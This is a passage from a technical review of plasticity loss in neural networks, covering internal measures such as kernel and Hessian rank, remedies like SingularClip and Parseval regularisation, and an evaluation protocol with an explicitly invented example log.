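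This matrix contains gradients of the loss on whole batches, not gradients of the output on single inputs, so its values are not comparable with those of a textbook eNTK. The agents also saw different data at each iteration, so some of the fall in rank may come from more repetitive experience. Still, the experiment shows that the method reduced gradient correlations, as intended, and that the agent learned better. In Starpilot and one other game, the researchers split the gradient of the penalty into a part along PPO's own gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Each part helped on its own, but the perpendicular part, which represents the decorrelating effect, helped more.

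C-CHAIN helped only a little outside reinforcement learning. On digit images with random labels, average accuracy was 15% with ordinary training, 25% with C-CHAIN and 86% when weights were pulled towards their initial values. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn builds up more in reinforcement learning because agents learn from their own changing predictions. Churn is therefore one of several causes of lost plasticity, and a network can lose much of its trainability in ways that reducing churn barely affects.

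Computing the kernel on $m$ inputs takes $m$ separate gradients. For 100 inputs and a network of 3 million weights, this requires either storing 300 million numbers or computing the dot products in pieces. Calculating the rank takes little compute, because the matrix has only $m$ rows.

### Changing data and targets

Wu and colleagues offer a theory of why value networks lose rank and gradient even on a single task. They treat each round of training as a new problem, because the agent has added data to its replay buffer and its targets have changed. Each round starts from the weights that solved the previous one.

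A very wide network with random weights has a full-rank kernel with probability 1, which is one of the conditions for proving that gradient descent reaches zero training error. Weights left over from the previous round are not guaranteed to give a full-rank kernel. This makes a collapse possible, but does not establish that one will happen or how fast.

The result about gradients is more specific. Suppose the buffer gains one episode per round and the network minimises its loss fully each time. At the start of round $k$, the gradient on the old data with the old targets is zero, so

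$$\nabla L_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla L_{\text{new}} + \text{(a term for the change in targets)}$$

After 10 rounds, the newest episode's gradient has a weight of one tenth, and after 1,000 rounds, one thousandth. Wu and colleagues argue that such small gradients can leave the network stuck near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

The decay is exact only at the last step of an episode, where the target term vanishes because there is no later value to predict. At earlier steps, moving targets can keep the gradient large. Many agents also discard old data once the buffer is full, which stops the share of new data from shrinking. A small gradient caused by this decay reflects the mixture of data in the loss, so it would slow an agent's learning without any damage to the network. The same weights might learn quickly from a buffer that held only the new task.

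The remedy follows from the formula. Sample Weight Decay draws recent experience more often, with a probability proportional to

$$w = \max\left(w_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}}{T}\right)$$

With $T$ set to 1 million steps, a sample that is 250,000 steps old gets a weight of 0.75. Wu and colleagues report better performance with TD3, a DQN variant and SAC on tasks with simulated bodies and on Atari games.

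### What the rank of the Hessian counts

The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature of the loss along independent directions, so the Hessian's rank is the number of these directions in which the loss curves. In practice, researchers count the eigenvalues above a small cut-off, because very few are exactly zero.

Prakash and colleagues choose the cut-off from the training budget. Near a minimum, $K$ gradient steps multiply the error along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^K$. A direction counts as fast if this factor is at most $\gamma$, which requires

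$$\lambda \ge \epsilon = \frac{1 - \gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta K}$$

The $\epsilon$-rank is the number of fast directions, meaning those with eigenvalues above a cut-off. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.23 for 1,000 steps and 0.023 for 10,000 steps, so the same network has more fast directions when it trains for longer. The $\epsilon$-rank is therefore unusually close to the definition of trainability, which also depends on a fixed training budget.

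For a simplified network whose pattern of active ReLU units never changes, Prakash and colleagues prove that more than a fraction $\gamma$ of a new task's initial error along slow directions remains after $K$ steps. A network can still succeed with few fast directions if the new task's error lies along them.

The tangent kernel and the Hessian are closely linked. If the rows of $J$ are the output gradients $g(x_i)$, the kernel is $JJ^\top$. With the loss equal to half the summed squared error, the main part of the Hessian is $J^\top J$. For the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 1.1)$ these are

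$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5.1 \\ 5.1 & 5.21 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4.2 \\ 4.2 & 2.21 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices differ, but both have eigenvalues of about 10.2 and 0.004. A network that cannot adjust two outputs separately therefore also has a nearly flat direction in its loss.

For classifiers, the loss adds a weight to each output. With two classes the weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. It is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. A network that enters a new task with confident predictions can have very little curvature even if its unweighted kernel is healthy. In a simplified network learning digits with shuffled pixels, Prakash and colleagues found that the rank of the unweighted kernel stayed fairly constant, while the rank of the weighted kernel fell along with training accuracy.

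### Approximating the Hessian

The digit classifier in these experiments has about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian would have nearly 8 trillion entries. Researchers have to estimate its rank without constructing the full matrix.

In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, the researchers replace the Hessian with a sum over $m$ training examples:

$$\hat H = \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i g_i^\top$$

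Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The non-zero eigenvalues of $\hat H$ are those of the $m$-by-$m$ matrix of dot products between these gradients, so this calculation is nearly the same as the one for Tang and colleagues' kernel. The resulting count cannot exceed $m$, which is far below the number of weights, so the researchers track its relative decline rather than its absolute value.

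Prakash and colleagues use the stochastic Lanczos method, which multiplies the Hessian by random vectors. Each product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient, and a modest number of them gives a smoothed estimate of the eigenvalue distribution. The earlier paper rejected Lanczos methods because they estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues well but not the many in the middle, which determine the rank. The smoothed estimate is good enough to show a broad collapse. An exact count of the eigenvalues above a small cut-off is less certain, since smoothing can push near-zero eigenvalues over it.

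### Collapse at the start of a new task

The earlier paper reported that the rank of the Hessian at the start of a task fell whenever its networks lost trainability, across sequences made from three image datasets. It also found that increasing the rank of the activations did not keep a network with leaky ReLU units trainable.

Prakash et al. (ICML 2026) examined the full eigenvalue spectrum. In one sequence, a network had to distinguish two new kinds of photograph in each task. After 50 tasks of ordinary training, the loss still curved in many directions at the start of a new task. By task 300, most of the eigenvalues had collapsed to near zero and only a few isolated ones remained. Tasks that started with a higher $\epsilon$-rank tended to end with higher test accuracy. The same was true of the shuffled-digit tasks. There, a network with L2 regularisation lost only about 1% in accuracy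 over the sequence, but its range of eigenvalues was still narrower than in networks that lost none.

The researchers took each reading before the network trained on the new task, so the spectrum had collapsed before the network failed to learn that task. This makes the measure useful as a warning, but it does not establish cause, since whatever flattened the loss could also have harmed learning in other ways. Prakash and colleagues say that their causal claim is based on experiments, not theory.

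For the classifier that gained five classes per task, the relationship between $\epsilon$-rank and success was unclear over all 20 tasks but clearer over the first ten. In early tasks, the new classes made up half or a third of the data and the rank was high. By the last task, the network had already trained on 95 of the 100 classes, so it began close to a solution, where the rank is normally low. A low $\epsilon$-rank at the start of a task can therefore mean that the network has already learned most of the task.

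Their remedy, L2-ER, combines an L2 penalty with a term that rewards a high effective rank of the activations. They justify the rank term with an approximation that treats each layer's block of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the activations entering the layer and the other from the gradients leaving it. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two matrices' ranks, so raising the rank of the activations should raise the rank of the Hessian. Computing singular values slows training, so the researchers apply the term only once every several steps.

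The reinforcement learning test was Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged body has to keep walking while the friction of the ground changes at regular intervals. Over five runs, ordinary training lost plasticity and L2-ER did not. L2 regularisation alone also prevented the loss of plasticity, as did three other established methods, but the activation-rank term alone did not, so there is little reason to think that L2-ER needed the rank term for this agent. Prakash and colleagues leave for future work the extension of their theory to reinforcement learning, where the policy and the value estimates keep changing the loss function.

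### SingularClip and the weights themselves

Looking for the imbalance in the weight matrices takes less computation, because their singular values can be computed without data or gradients. The August 2026 paper by Kastner and colleagues also has the term "spectral collapse" in its title, but uses it for the singular values of each layer's weights rather than for the Hessian. The two are connected because weak directions in the weights shrink the gradients passing back through them, and those gradients are one of the two factors in the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian.

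The paper's experiments on equal-norm networks showed that this imbalance slows learning. Kastner and colleagues also trained networks to memorise random digit labels in 35 successive tasks. A higher condition number at the start of a task was associated with lower average training accuracy during it. Like the Hessian readings, this is a correlation across tasks and runs.

With $c = 4$, the value used in reinforcement learning, SingularClip's limits are 0.25 and 4. A layer with singular values 10, 1 and 0.01 ends up with 4, 1 and 0.25, and its condition number drops from 1,000 to 16. The clipped matrix is the closest to the original of all matrices within the limits, so the method discards as little of what the network has learned as the limits allow. Both limits are needed to keep the small singular values from shrinking and the weights from growing.

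Periodic resets discard much more, which hurt performance in one experiment. In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to stand, agents needed about 400,000 steps to earn any reward. A SAC agent that was reset every 200,000 steps never earned any. The agent with SingularClip applied at the same intervals earned reward and outperformed SAC with no intervention.

Kastner and colleagues then replaced the resets in BRO, a strong recent agent that relies on them, with SingularClip. On a standard suite of simulated control tasks, with 20 runs, the modified agent scored significantly higher than the original until about 800,000 steps. After that the two performed about equally, possibly because BRO makes its last reset at 750,000 steps and then has time to recover.

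## Do the internal measures predict later learning?

An internal measure is useful to an evaluator if it predicts how well the network will learn later. Many studies show only that a measure and performance worsened together over a long run, which is weak evidence because almost every property of a network drifts during long training. Better tests compare the measure with direct probes of the network's ability to learn, change the measured property on purpose, or check whether the measure can identify in advance which networks will fail.

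### Early negative results

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks built from image datasets. The agent sees an image and chooses one of ten actions. In the basic task, it earns a reward if the action matches the image's label. A second version assigns the labels at random, and a third rewards only one of the ten labels. The researchers regularly probed a copy of each network and recorded its weight norm, the rank of its weight matrices, and the rank and sparsity of its activations.

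They reasoned that a property that causes loss of plasticity should correlate with it in the same direction in every setting. None of the four properties they tested did. For weight norm and weight rank, the sign of the correlation changed between colour photographs and handwritten digits. For activation rank and sparsity, it changed with the reward function. Many settings showed no correlation, and the correlations in the rest were weak.

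Weak correlations easily change sign by chance. If the 128 agents were spread evenly over the three tasks and two kinds of picture, each combination would have only about 21, and the agents also differed in their optimisers. The reversals are therefore good evidence that the four measures predict little, but they give little reason to think that any of them has the opposite meaning in some settings.

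*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* used a stricter standard, rejecting an explanation if its trend disagreed with the training error for even one activation function. Four explanations failed on the small digit problem, where leaky ReLU networks lost trainability and tanh networks did not. For example, the leaky ReLU network's updates grew, so shrinking updates cannot explain its decline. The tanh network's activation rank fell, although the network kept learning.

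The tanh network is a less convincing counterexample than it looks, because it lost trainability on the full set of digits. Its falling rank on the small problem may have been an early sign of a weakness that such easy tasks could not reveal.

### Giving new agents the symptoms

Correlations cannot show whether large or low-rank weights harm learning by themselves. A more direct test is to give these properties to an untrained network. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024) did this in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, using a variant of PPO on 19 simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs per task. The agents' networks had two hidden layers of 64 units.

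For the first test, they multiplied the initial weight matrices by constants up to 8, instead of the default $\sqrt{2}$. This covered the range of weight norms they normally saw during training, and success rates barely changed. The genetic algorithm's networks had kept learning with very large weights, which left open whether gradient descent could train such networks too. On these tasks, it could train networks with initial weights almost six times their usual size, although the genetic algorithm's weights grew much more than that.

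In the second test, they projected the initial weights onto a random lower-dimensional subspace and rescaled each unit's weights to almost their original length. An intermediate number of dimensions gave the best results. Reducing the rank sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so a low weight rank alone did not make a network hard to train.

Three features of the design limit these conclusions. Chung and colleagues chose the 19 tasks because their agent could learn them well within a million steps, so a slightly damaged network might still succeed. Multiplying a matrix by a constant also does not change the relative sizes of its singular values, whereas training tends to make them more uneven. Finally, each agent learned only one task, starting with a fresh optimiser.

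Their experiments with task sequences gave a different picture. Parseval regularisation adds a penalty for each hidden layer's weight matrix $W$:

$$\lambda\,\lVert WW^\top - sI\rVert_F^2$$

The penalty pushes the weight vectors of different units to be perpendicular and of equal length, $\sqrt{s}$, which makes all the singular values equal. On 20 sequences of ten robot-arm tasks, it improved success more than layer normalisation, shrink-and-perturb or a pull towards the initial weights. It also kept the stable rank of the weight matrices close to its maximum, while under the other methods it soon dropped, often below 10.

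Chung and colleagues then tested the two parts of the penalty separately. Fixing only the lengths of the weight vectors, which stops the norm from growing, helped a little. Fixing only the angles between them helped more, and the full penalty helped most. They suggest that a high rank may help only if the network keeps it throughout training. The penalty may instead work through some other property that changes with the rank. They conclude that large norms and low ranks cause problems in combination with other aspects of optimisation.

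### A high-rank network that cannot learn

Wang and colleagues proved that a network can have nearly the highest possible ranks and still be unable to learn a simple task.

With $n = 100$, there are 100 possible inputs, and input $i$ is a list of 100 numbers with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of at least 100 ReLU units and a single output. For $i$ from 1 to 98, hidden unit $i$ outputs 0.5 on input $i$ and 0 on every other input. On inputs 99 and 100, every hidden unit outputs 0. The output weights are all zero, so the network outputs 0 on every input.

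Its internal measures look excellent. The representation matrix has 98 singular values of 0.5, which gives an entropy rank of 98. The 99% energy rank is also 98, because 97 of these equal values make up just under 99% of the total. The tangent kernel has 98 eigenvalues of 0.25, so its energy rank is 98 too. If the layer has exactly 100 units, only 2% are dormant.

The new task is to output 1 on input 99, −1 on input 100, and 0 on all the others. The network is already right on the first 98 inputs, so the error there is zero. It is wrong on the last two, but every hidden unit is off for those inputs and the output weights are zero, so no gradient reaches any weight. The gradient is therefore zero for every example, and the weights never change, whatever the learning rate, batch size or number of steps. The k-step gain, the share of the initial loss that training removes, is 0 for every $k$.

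The result depends on the task. If inputs 1 and 2 had the targets 1 and −1 instead, the ranks would be the same, but one step with a suitable learning rate would reduce the loss to zero.

Wang and colleagues compare the stuck network with a very wide one whose hidden weights are random and whose output weights are zero. With a well-chosen learning rate, this network almost certainly removes nearly all the loss on the original task in one step. Applying the same formulas to it, in the limit of great width, gives:

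| Reading | Stuck network | Wide random network |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank of activations | 98 | 88 |
| 99% energy rank of activations | 98 | 98 |
| 99% energy rank of tangent kernel | 98 | 1 |
| Gain after one step | 0 | Close to 1 |

Anyone who chose between the two networks by entropy rank or kernel rank would pick the one that cannot learn. The random network's kernel rank of 1 does reflect a real weakness, though. Any two inputs switch on many of the same units, so one shared pattern dominates the kernel. The learning rate in the proof works because the task's targets have no component along that pattern. At that rate, any error along the pattern would grow about a hundredfold per step. At half the largest stable rate, the random network would remove only about 2% of the loss in the first step, while the stuck network removes none.

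A second theorem covers binary classification. In that construction the hidden units do respond, but the gradients from the two classes average to exactly zero over the full dataset. Individual examples still have non-zero gradients, so training on small random batches might still allow the network to learn.

Wang and colleagues describe both constructions as stylised and do not expect ordinary training to produce them. A trained network is unlikely to have output weights of exactly zero. The theorems show that high ranks do not guarantee later learning, but not how often networks with high ranks fail to learn in practice.

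### Optimisation readiness

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that uses the new task's targets. Let $L$ be the network's loss on the task, $g$ the gradient over the whole task, and $\hat g$ the gradient on one random batch. Optimisation readiness is the product of two ratios:

$$OR = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L} \times \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g\rVert^2}$$

The first ratio, gradient strength, is large if the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. The second, gradient reliability, lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the gradients of different batches disagree. For example, if the loss is 0.5, the squared length of the full gradient is 0.2 and the average squared length of a batch gradient is 0.8, then the strength is 0.4, the reliability is 0.25 and the readiness is 0.1. The stuck network has no gradient, so its readiness is 0.

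The formula comes from a standard bound on gradient descent. If the gradient cannot change faster than a constant $\beta$ allows, and the learning rate $\eta$ is below $\beta^{-1}$ times the reliability, then

$$G^{(1)} \ge \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta}\,OR$$

Here $G^{(1)}$ is the one-step gain and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, is $\eta\beta$ divided by the reliability. High readiness therefore guarantees some progress in the first step if the learning rate suits the network, but it guarantees nothing about later steps.

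Wang and colleagues tested the measures on the checkpoints from their bit-string and shuffled-digit sequences. The table gives the share of checkpoint pairs that each measure ranked in the same order as their k-step gains. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

| Measure | Bit strings, 1 step | Bit strings, 100 steps | Shuffled digits, 1 step | Shuffled digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
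| Optimisation readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Tangent-kernel rank | 0.765 | 0.779 | Not computed | Not computed |
| Hessian rank | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Entropy rank of activations | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| 99% energy rank of activations | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

Optimisation readiness ranked first in every comparison, but its one-step score is less impressive than it looks. With a small learning rate, one step reduces the loss by almost exactly $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is nearly $\eta$ times the gradient strength, so predicting the reduction from gradient strength is close to measuring it directly. When Wang and colleagues applied the digit checkpoints to a new task with pictures of clothing, gradient strength alone scored 0.969 and optimisation readiness 0.971. The 100-step results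 are more informative because by then the network has moved well away from the point where the measure was taken.

The gains were measured with plain gradient descent, although the networks had been trained with Adam. Because Adam rescales its steps, a measure based on gradient size may predict the gain less well for the many reinforcement learning agents that use Adam.

Entropy rank was right 87% of the time at 100 steps on the shuffled digits, close to optimisation readiness at 90%, and it needs no targets. It did worse on the bit strings, where the networks had only five units per hidden layer and rank has little room to vary. The 99% energy rank of such a layer can take only a few whole-number values, and the scoring counts a tie as a mistake.

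On the digits, the share of active units predicted trainability worse than guessing. Its score of 0.346 means that, of two checkpoints, the one with more active units was usually less trainable. The dormant-unit hypothesis predicts the opposite, though the same measure scored above 0.5 on the bit strings. Hessian rank, which *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* had proposed as the consistent explanation, was no better than activation rank on the digits and clearly worse after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues estimated Hessian rank on the digits from only 128 examples, which may have contributed to its poor result.

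Optimisation readiness needs labelled data from the new task, and an evaluator with such data could also run a short probe. The measure takes less compute, however, because it requires some gradients but no training. It remained the most accurate measure on the bit strings when computed from just ten examples, but on the digits its accuracy fell with smaller samples, sometimes below that of activation rank computed on the full data.

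### Local redundancy and the effect of time

Comparing checkpoints from one long run favours any measure that changes steadily. If trainability mostly declines after an early peak, a measure that falls steadily for unrelated reasons will still rank many pairs of checkpoints correctly. To avoid this, *Local Redundancy* removes the effect of time before calculating correlations.

Local redundancy comes from the theory of data compression. The redundancy of a family of models is the extra loss, in the worst case, from having to predict a list of labels without knowing which model in the family fits them best. A family that can fit many different labellings has high redundancy. Local redundancy is the redundancy of the family of networks that the current network can reach with one small gradient step on any data.

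Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a real network, but the paper proves a lower bound. Take any set of inputs $x$ and draw random labels $y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities $P_\theta$. A step of size $\epsilon$ towards those labels lowers their loss by about $\epsilon$ times the squared length of the gradient, and the bound is the average of this reduction:

$$R(\theta,\epsilon) \ge \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\left[\lVert\nabla L(\theta; x, y)\rVert^2\right] + O(\epsilon^2)$$

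In practice, the measure is the average squared gradient length on 5,000 artificial pictures of coloured rectangles and circles, which the network never trains on. Like activation rank, the measure needs no data from the next task.

The main experiment trained an image classifier with about 5.5 million parameters on a sequence of 3,000 tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The paper compared each measure at the end of each task with average accuracy on the next ten tasks, after subtracting what the task's position in the sequence could predict.

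| Measure | Correlation with later accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Weight norm | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Gradient size on the task's own data | 0.016 | 0.050 |

Local redundancy was the best predictor of later accuracy, but all of these correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.089 accounts for about 0.8% of the variation in later accuracy, and one of 0.046 for about 0.2%. Local redundancy's lead over weight norm is also smaller under rank correlation, which depends only on order (0.088 against 0.071).

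Part of the reason is noise in the target. Some pairs of photographs, such as two similar breeds of dog, are much harder to tell apart than others, and these random differences limit what any measure of the network could predict. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the noise but does not remove it. The paper does not estimate how high the correlation could have been, so we cannot tell how much of the predictable variation local redundancy captured. The introduction lists effective rank among the measures that local redundancy beat, but the table has no result for it.

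The correlation with forgetting was somewhat higher, at 0.13, but had a large margin of error. Networks with high local redundancy tended to lose more accuracy on earlier tasks when they trained on the next task. An evaluator who selected for high local redundancy might therefore get more forgetting as well as faster learning.

The second experiment pretrained a network to forecast readings from one electricity transformer, chose among its saved copies, and fine-tuned the chosen copies on another transformer. Averaged over 120 pretraining runs, the final error was 0.1937 when copies were chosen for the highest local redundancy and 0.1952 when they were chosen for the lowest validation loss. Choosing the copy with the fewest dormant units or the smallest weights was worse than using validation loss. These differences are small compared with the benefit of pretraining, since a network trained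 from scratch ended at 0.2168. The best method was a simple probe task, which briefly trained a new output layer on the second transformer's data and kept the copy that did best. Its final error was 0.1918.

### Early warning in reinforcement learning

All the ranking tests so far used supervised learning. Reinforcement learning can fail in other ways, and two 2026 studies show how these make later learning harder to predict.

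Early falls in activation rank and early growth in value estimates both helped Bu and colleagues forecast which SAC value networks would diverge. The agents made four updates per environment step, and the researchers stopped a run if its value network's loss exceeded 100 million or its value estimates exceeded one million. Within 80,000 steps, this happened to 31 of 64 runs on the two-legged Walker2d body and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant. Runs on the same body differed only in their random seeds, so they offer a clean test of whether early measurements can predict divergence.

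At 15,000 steps, the researchers fitted a forecast on all runs but one and applied it to the remaining run. They also simulated a rule that abandons a run if the measure crosses a threshold. A correct decision saves the steps a failing run would still have used, while a wrong one wastes a full run of 80,000 steps.

| Measure at 15,000 steps | Forecast score, Walker2d | Forecast score, Ant | Steps saved, Walker2d | Steps saved, Ant |
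|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 | 444,000 | 247,000 |
| Drop in activation rank | 0.79 | 0.94 | 438,000 | 151,000 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 | −261,000 | −80,000 |

A forecast score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance. The saving of 444,000 steps is about a tenth of the steps used in the Walker2d runs. A rule based on the drop in rank saved nearly as much on Walker2d but much less on Ant. Dormant units gave no useful warning. Their scores below 0.5 may come from fitting on all but one run, which tends to push an uninformative measure's score below chance, rather than from dormancy protecting the network.

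The successful forecasts have limits. Bu and colleagues calibrated the abort threshold separately for each task. Forecasts based on the growth of value estimates were no better than chance with another algorithm, TD3. Networks of standard width did not diverge in a shorter test. The forecasts also concerned instability within one task, so they do not show that a drop in rank predicts slow learning on the next.

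In one of their experiments, adding layer normalisation to the value network on Walker2d improved every internal measure but made the agent perform worse. It kept the rank high, left hardly any units dormant and slowed the growth of the value estimates. None of the 32 normalised runs diverged, compared with 17 of the 32 ordinary runs with the same seeds. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. These runs were short, and the gap might close with more training.

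### Lost plasticity and unstable value learning

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents with noisy sensors or motors. They gave the agents layer normalisation, periodic resets, both or neither, and compared the agents' probe scores with their returns. For each run with sensor noise, they plotted the value network's probe score, averaged over training, against the final return.

On a task where a four-legged body learns to run, most agents that ended no better than a random policy had a severe loss of plasticity, and agents with higher probe scores tended to get more reward. More sensor noise produced more agents with low probe scores. The relationship between probe scores and reward was weaker on a humanoid walking task, where agents that had lost only a little plasticity often failed when the noise was high, and some failed without any noise. On the easiest task, where a two-legged body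 learns to run, the relationship was slightly negative. Sensor noise left the networks more plastic on average there, perhaps because it stopped them from settling too early on simple behaviour.

These associations within a run are not forecasts, because the average includes probes taken late in training. An agent that fails to improve may also keep collecting poor data that damage its network further, and Bordne and Biedenkapp argue that the influence runs in both directions. If a direct probe is associated with high returns on one task and slightly lower returns on another, internal measures used as substitutes that need less computation are unlikely to do better.

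The worst failures came from diverging value estimates. With the strongest sensor noise, ordinary SAC's estimates grew out of control on the four-legged task but not on the humanoid one. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable value learning causes sudden, catastrophic failures, while loss of plasticity alone tends to cause gradual declines.

The effects of the remedies support this distinction. Layer normalisation mainly prevented the value estimates from diverging but still allowed some loss of plasticity. Resets addressed both problems and worked best under sensor noise, where adding layer normalisation to them lowered scores at every noise level tested. An evaluator who saw only a falling probe score in the four-legged task could easily have blamed a slow loss of plasticity and missed the diverging values.

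### Diagnosis without prediction

Defenders of internal measures can reply that these tests are too strict. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* itself acknowledges that a correlated property "can be useful for diagnosis" without being a cause. The 2023 papers rejected any measure whose relationship with plasticity changed between settings. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but someone monitoring one agent on one kind of task needs only a relationship that holds for that agent and task.

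For example, the fall in rank that Bu and colleagues observed helped to identify the runs that would fail, but nobody has shown that it caused the divergence. Similarly, Chung and colleagues found that agents with higher policy entropy, meaning more random choices, often did better, but rewarding entropy directly brought little improvement. Chung and colleagues suggest that better agents reach more unfamiliar states, where their choices are still random. High entropy would then be a sign of good learning rather than its cause, which would explain why rewarding it helped so little.

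Internal measures can also narrow down the reason for a decline that a probe has already found. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* describes a case from Freeway, an Atari game in which agents tend either to reach the maximum score or to learn nothing. The gradients of different inputs became more independent in the runs that made progress but stayed closely aligned in the runs that never improved. The researchers used only three runs per game and could not tell whether the alignment was a cause or a symptom, but the pattern suggests investigating interference between inputs first. They found no such pattern between the agents' scores and the curvature of the loss.

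Diagnosis with internal measures still depends on calibration. A weight norm that accompanies learning problems in one environment may be harmless in another, and a threshold fitted to one algorithm can fail for the next. Given the counterexample by Wang and colleagues, good values on these measures also cannot outweigh a probe that shows no learning.

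## Reporting internal measures beside task success

Internal measures predict later learning too loosely to replace a direct test, but evaluators can use them to decide when a test is worth running and which part of the network to examine. To do this, they need to record internal measures and task success from the same runs, in enough detail for another group to repeat the work.

### What existing tools record

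Plasticine, a software package from Yuan and colleagues, comes closest to a standard tool. It provides more than 13 methods for preserving plasticity, grouped into resets, normalisation layers, penalties, activation functions and optimisers. Each method has its own file, which also contains the learning algorithm and the environment settings. During training, Plasticine records the share of dormant units, several versions of activation rank, and the sizes of the weights and gradients.

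Its scenarios come in three levels. In the first, an agent learns one ordinary task, such as the Atari game Demon Attack, which Klein and colleagues list among the games commonly used to study plasticity loss. In the second, the task changes at known times. One sequence has ten levels of a ProcGen game, with 2 million steps per level. In another, a simulated dog learns to stand, walk, run and trot, for 1 million steps each. The third uses Craftax, an open-ended game with no clear task boundaries.

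Yuan and colleagues call the accurate measurement of plasticity an open research question and suggest tracking several indicators together. These indicators describe the state of the network, so an evaluator still needs a fresh network for comparison to find out whether that state slows learning. Plasticine's layer-reset method can provide one for each task by replacing all the weights at every task switch. The evaluator should also clear the optimiser's running averages at each switch.

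Other papers report similar measures under inconsistent names. Plasticine uses "effective rank" for the entropy formula, while *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it for the 99% energy rank. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses "feature rank" for the number of components that account for 99% of the variance.

A report that names the formula may also need to name the matrix it was applied to. Nisioti and colleagues apply the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, which are the squared singular values of the gradient matrix. If the gradient matrix had singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, its entropy rank would be 2.2, but the kernel's would be 1.2.

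### A protocol for one agent

An evaluator could combine the practices of these studies as follows:

1. Fix the task order, the step budget and a success threshold, such as 80%, before any run. Test the agent at regular intervals within each task, so that the learning curve shows how many steps it needed to reach the threshold.
2. Train a fresh network on every task with the same budget and settings. Divide the agent's steps to threshold by the fresh network's.
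3. Collect a probe batch with equal numbers of inputs from every task, and never change it. The batch should have several times as many inputs as the widest layer has units.
4. Save a copy of the agent at the start of each task and at a few points within it. Run the probe batch through every copy and compute the internal measures for each layer of the policy and value networks.
5. At several task boundaries, train a copy on held-out probe tasks, and record the starting loss and the k-step gain.
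6. Repeat everything with at least five random seeds and publish the curve of each run.
7. State every formula, including thresholds, whether the activations were centred, and the value assigned to a layer that outputs only zeros.

The steps-to-threshold score needs a rule for runs that never reach the threshold. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a run as successful if it reaches a 98% success rate within 2 million steps. It reports the share of successful runs and the steps they took, with 100 runs per setting. Averaging only the successful runs can make a method look faster when more of its runs fail. If three runs need 200,000, 300,000 and 900,000 steps, the average is about 467,000. With a limit of 800,000 steps, the slowest run fails and the average of the other two is 250,000.

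Measuring each layer separately can reveal damage that an average hides. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, more than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant. In a network of ten equal layers, such a layer would raise the overall share of dormant units by only about 9.5 percentage points.

The choice of inputs also affects the readings. Nisioti and colleagues compute the share of dormant units on a fixed batch but the kernel rank on 128 states of the current task. Using current states shows how the network responds to what it is about to learn, but a reading may then change between tasks because of the inputs rather than the network. Reporting each measure on both batches avoids this ambiguity. In environments without task boundaries, such as Craftax, the evaluator can save copies of the network at fixed intervals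 and rely on the probe tasks.

### An invented ten-task log

Suppose an agent learns ten tasks, with 1 million steps for each. The numbers below are invented, and each is an average over five runs. The internal measures are taken at the start of each task from the last hidden layer of the value network, which has 256 units. Weight size is the root mean square of the weights relative to its initial value.

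| Task | Final success | Agent's steps to 80% (thousands) | Fresh network's steps (thousands) | Ratio | Entropy rank | Weight size | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 170 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 270 | 320 | 0.84 | 118 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 250 | 280 | 0.89 | 115 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 390 | 400 | 0.98 | 110 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 320 | 300 | 1.07 | 104 | 1.9 | 5% |
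| 6 | 0.90 | 290 | 250 | 1.16 | 97 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 7 | 0.90 | 400 | 310 | 1.29 | 88 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 610 | 420 | 1.45 | 80 | 2.4 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.91 | 480 | 290 | 1.66 | 71 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 560 | 300 | 1.87 | 63 | 2.7 | 16% |

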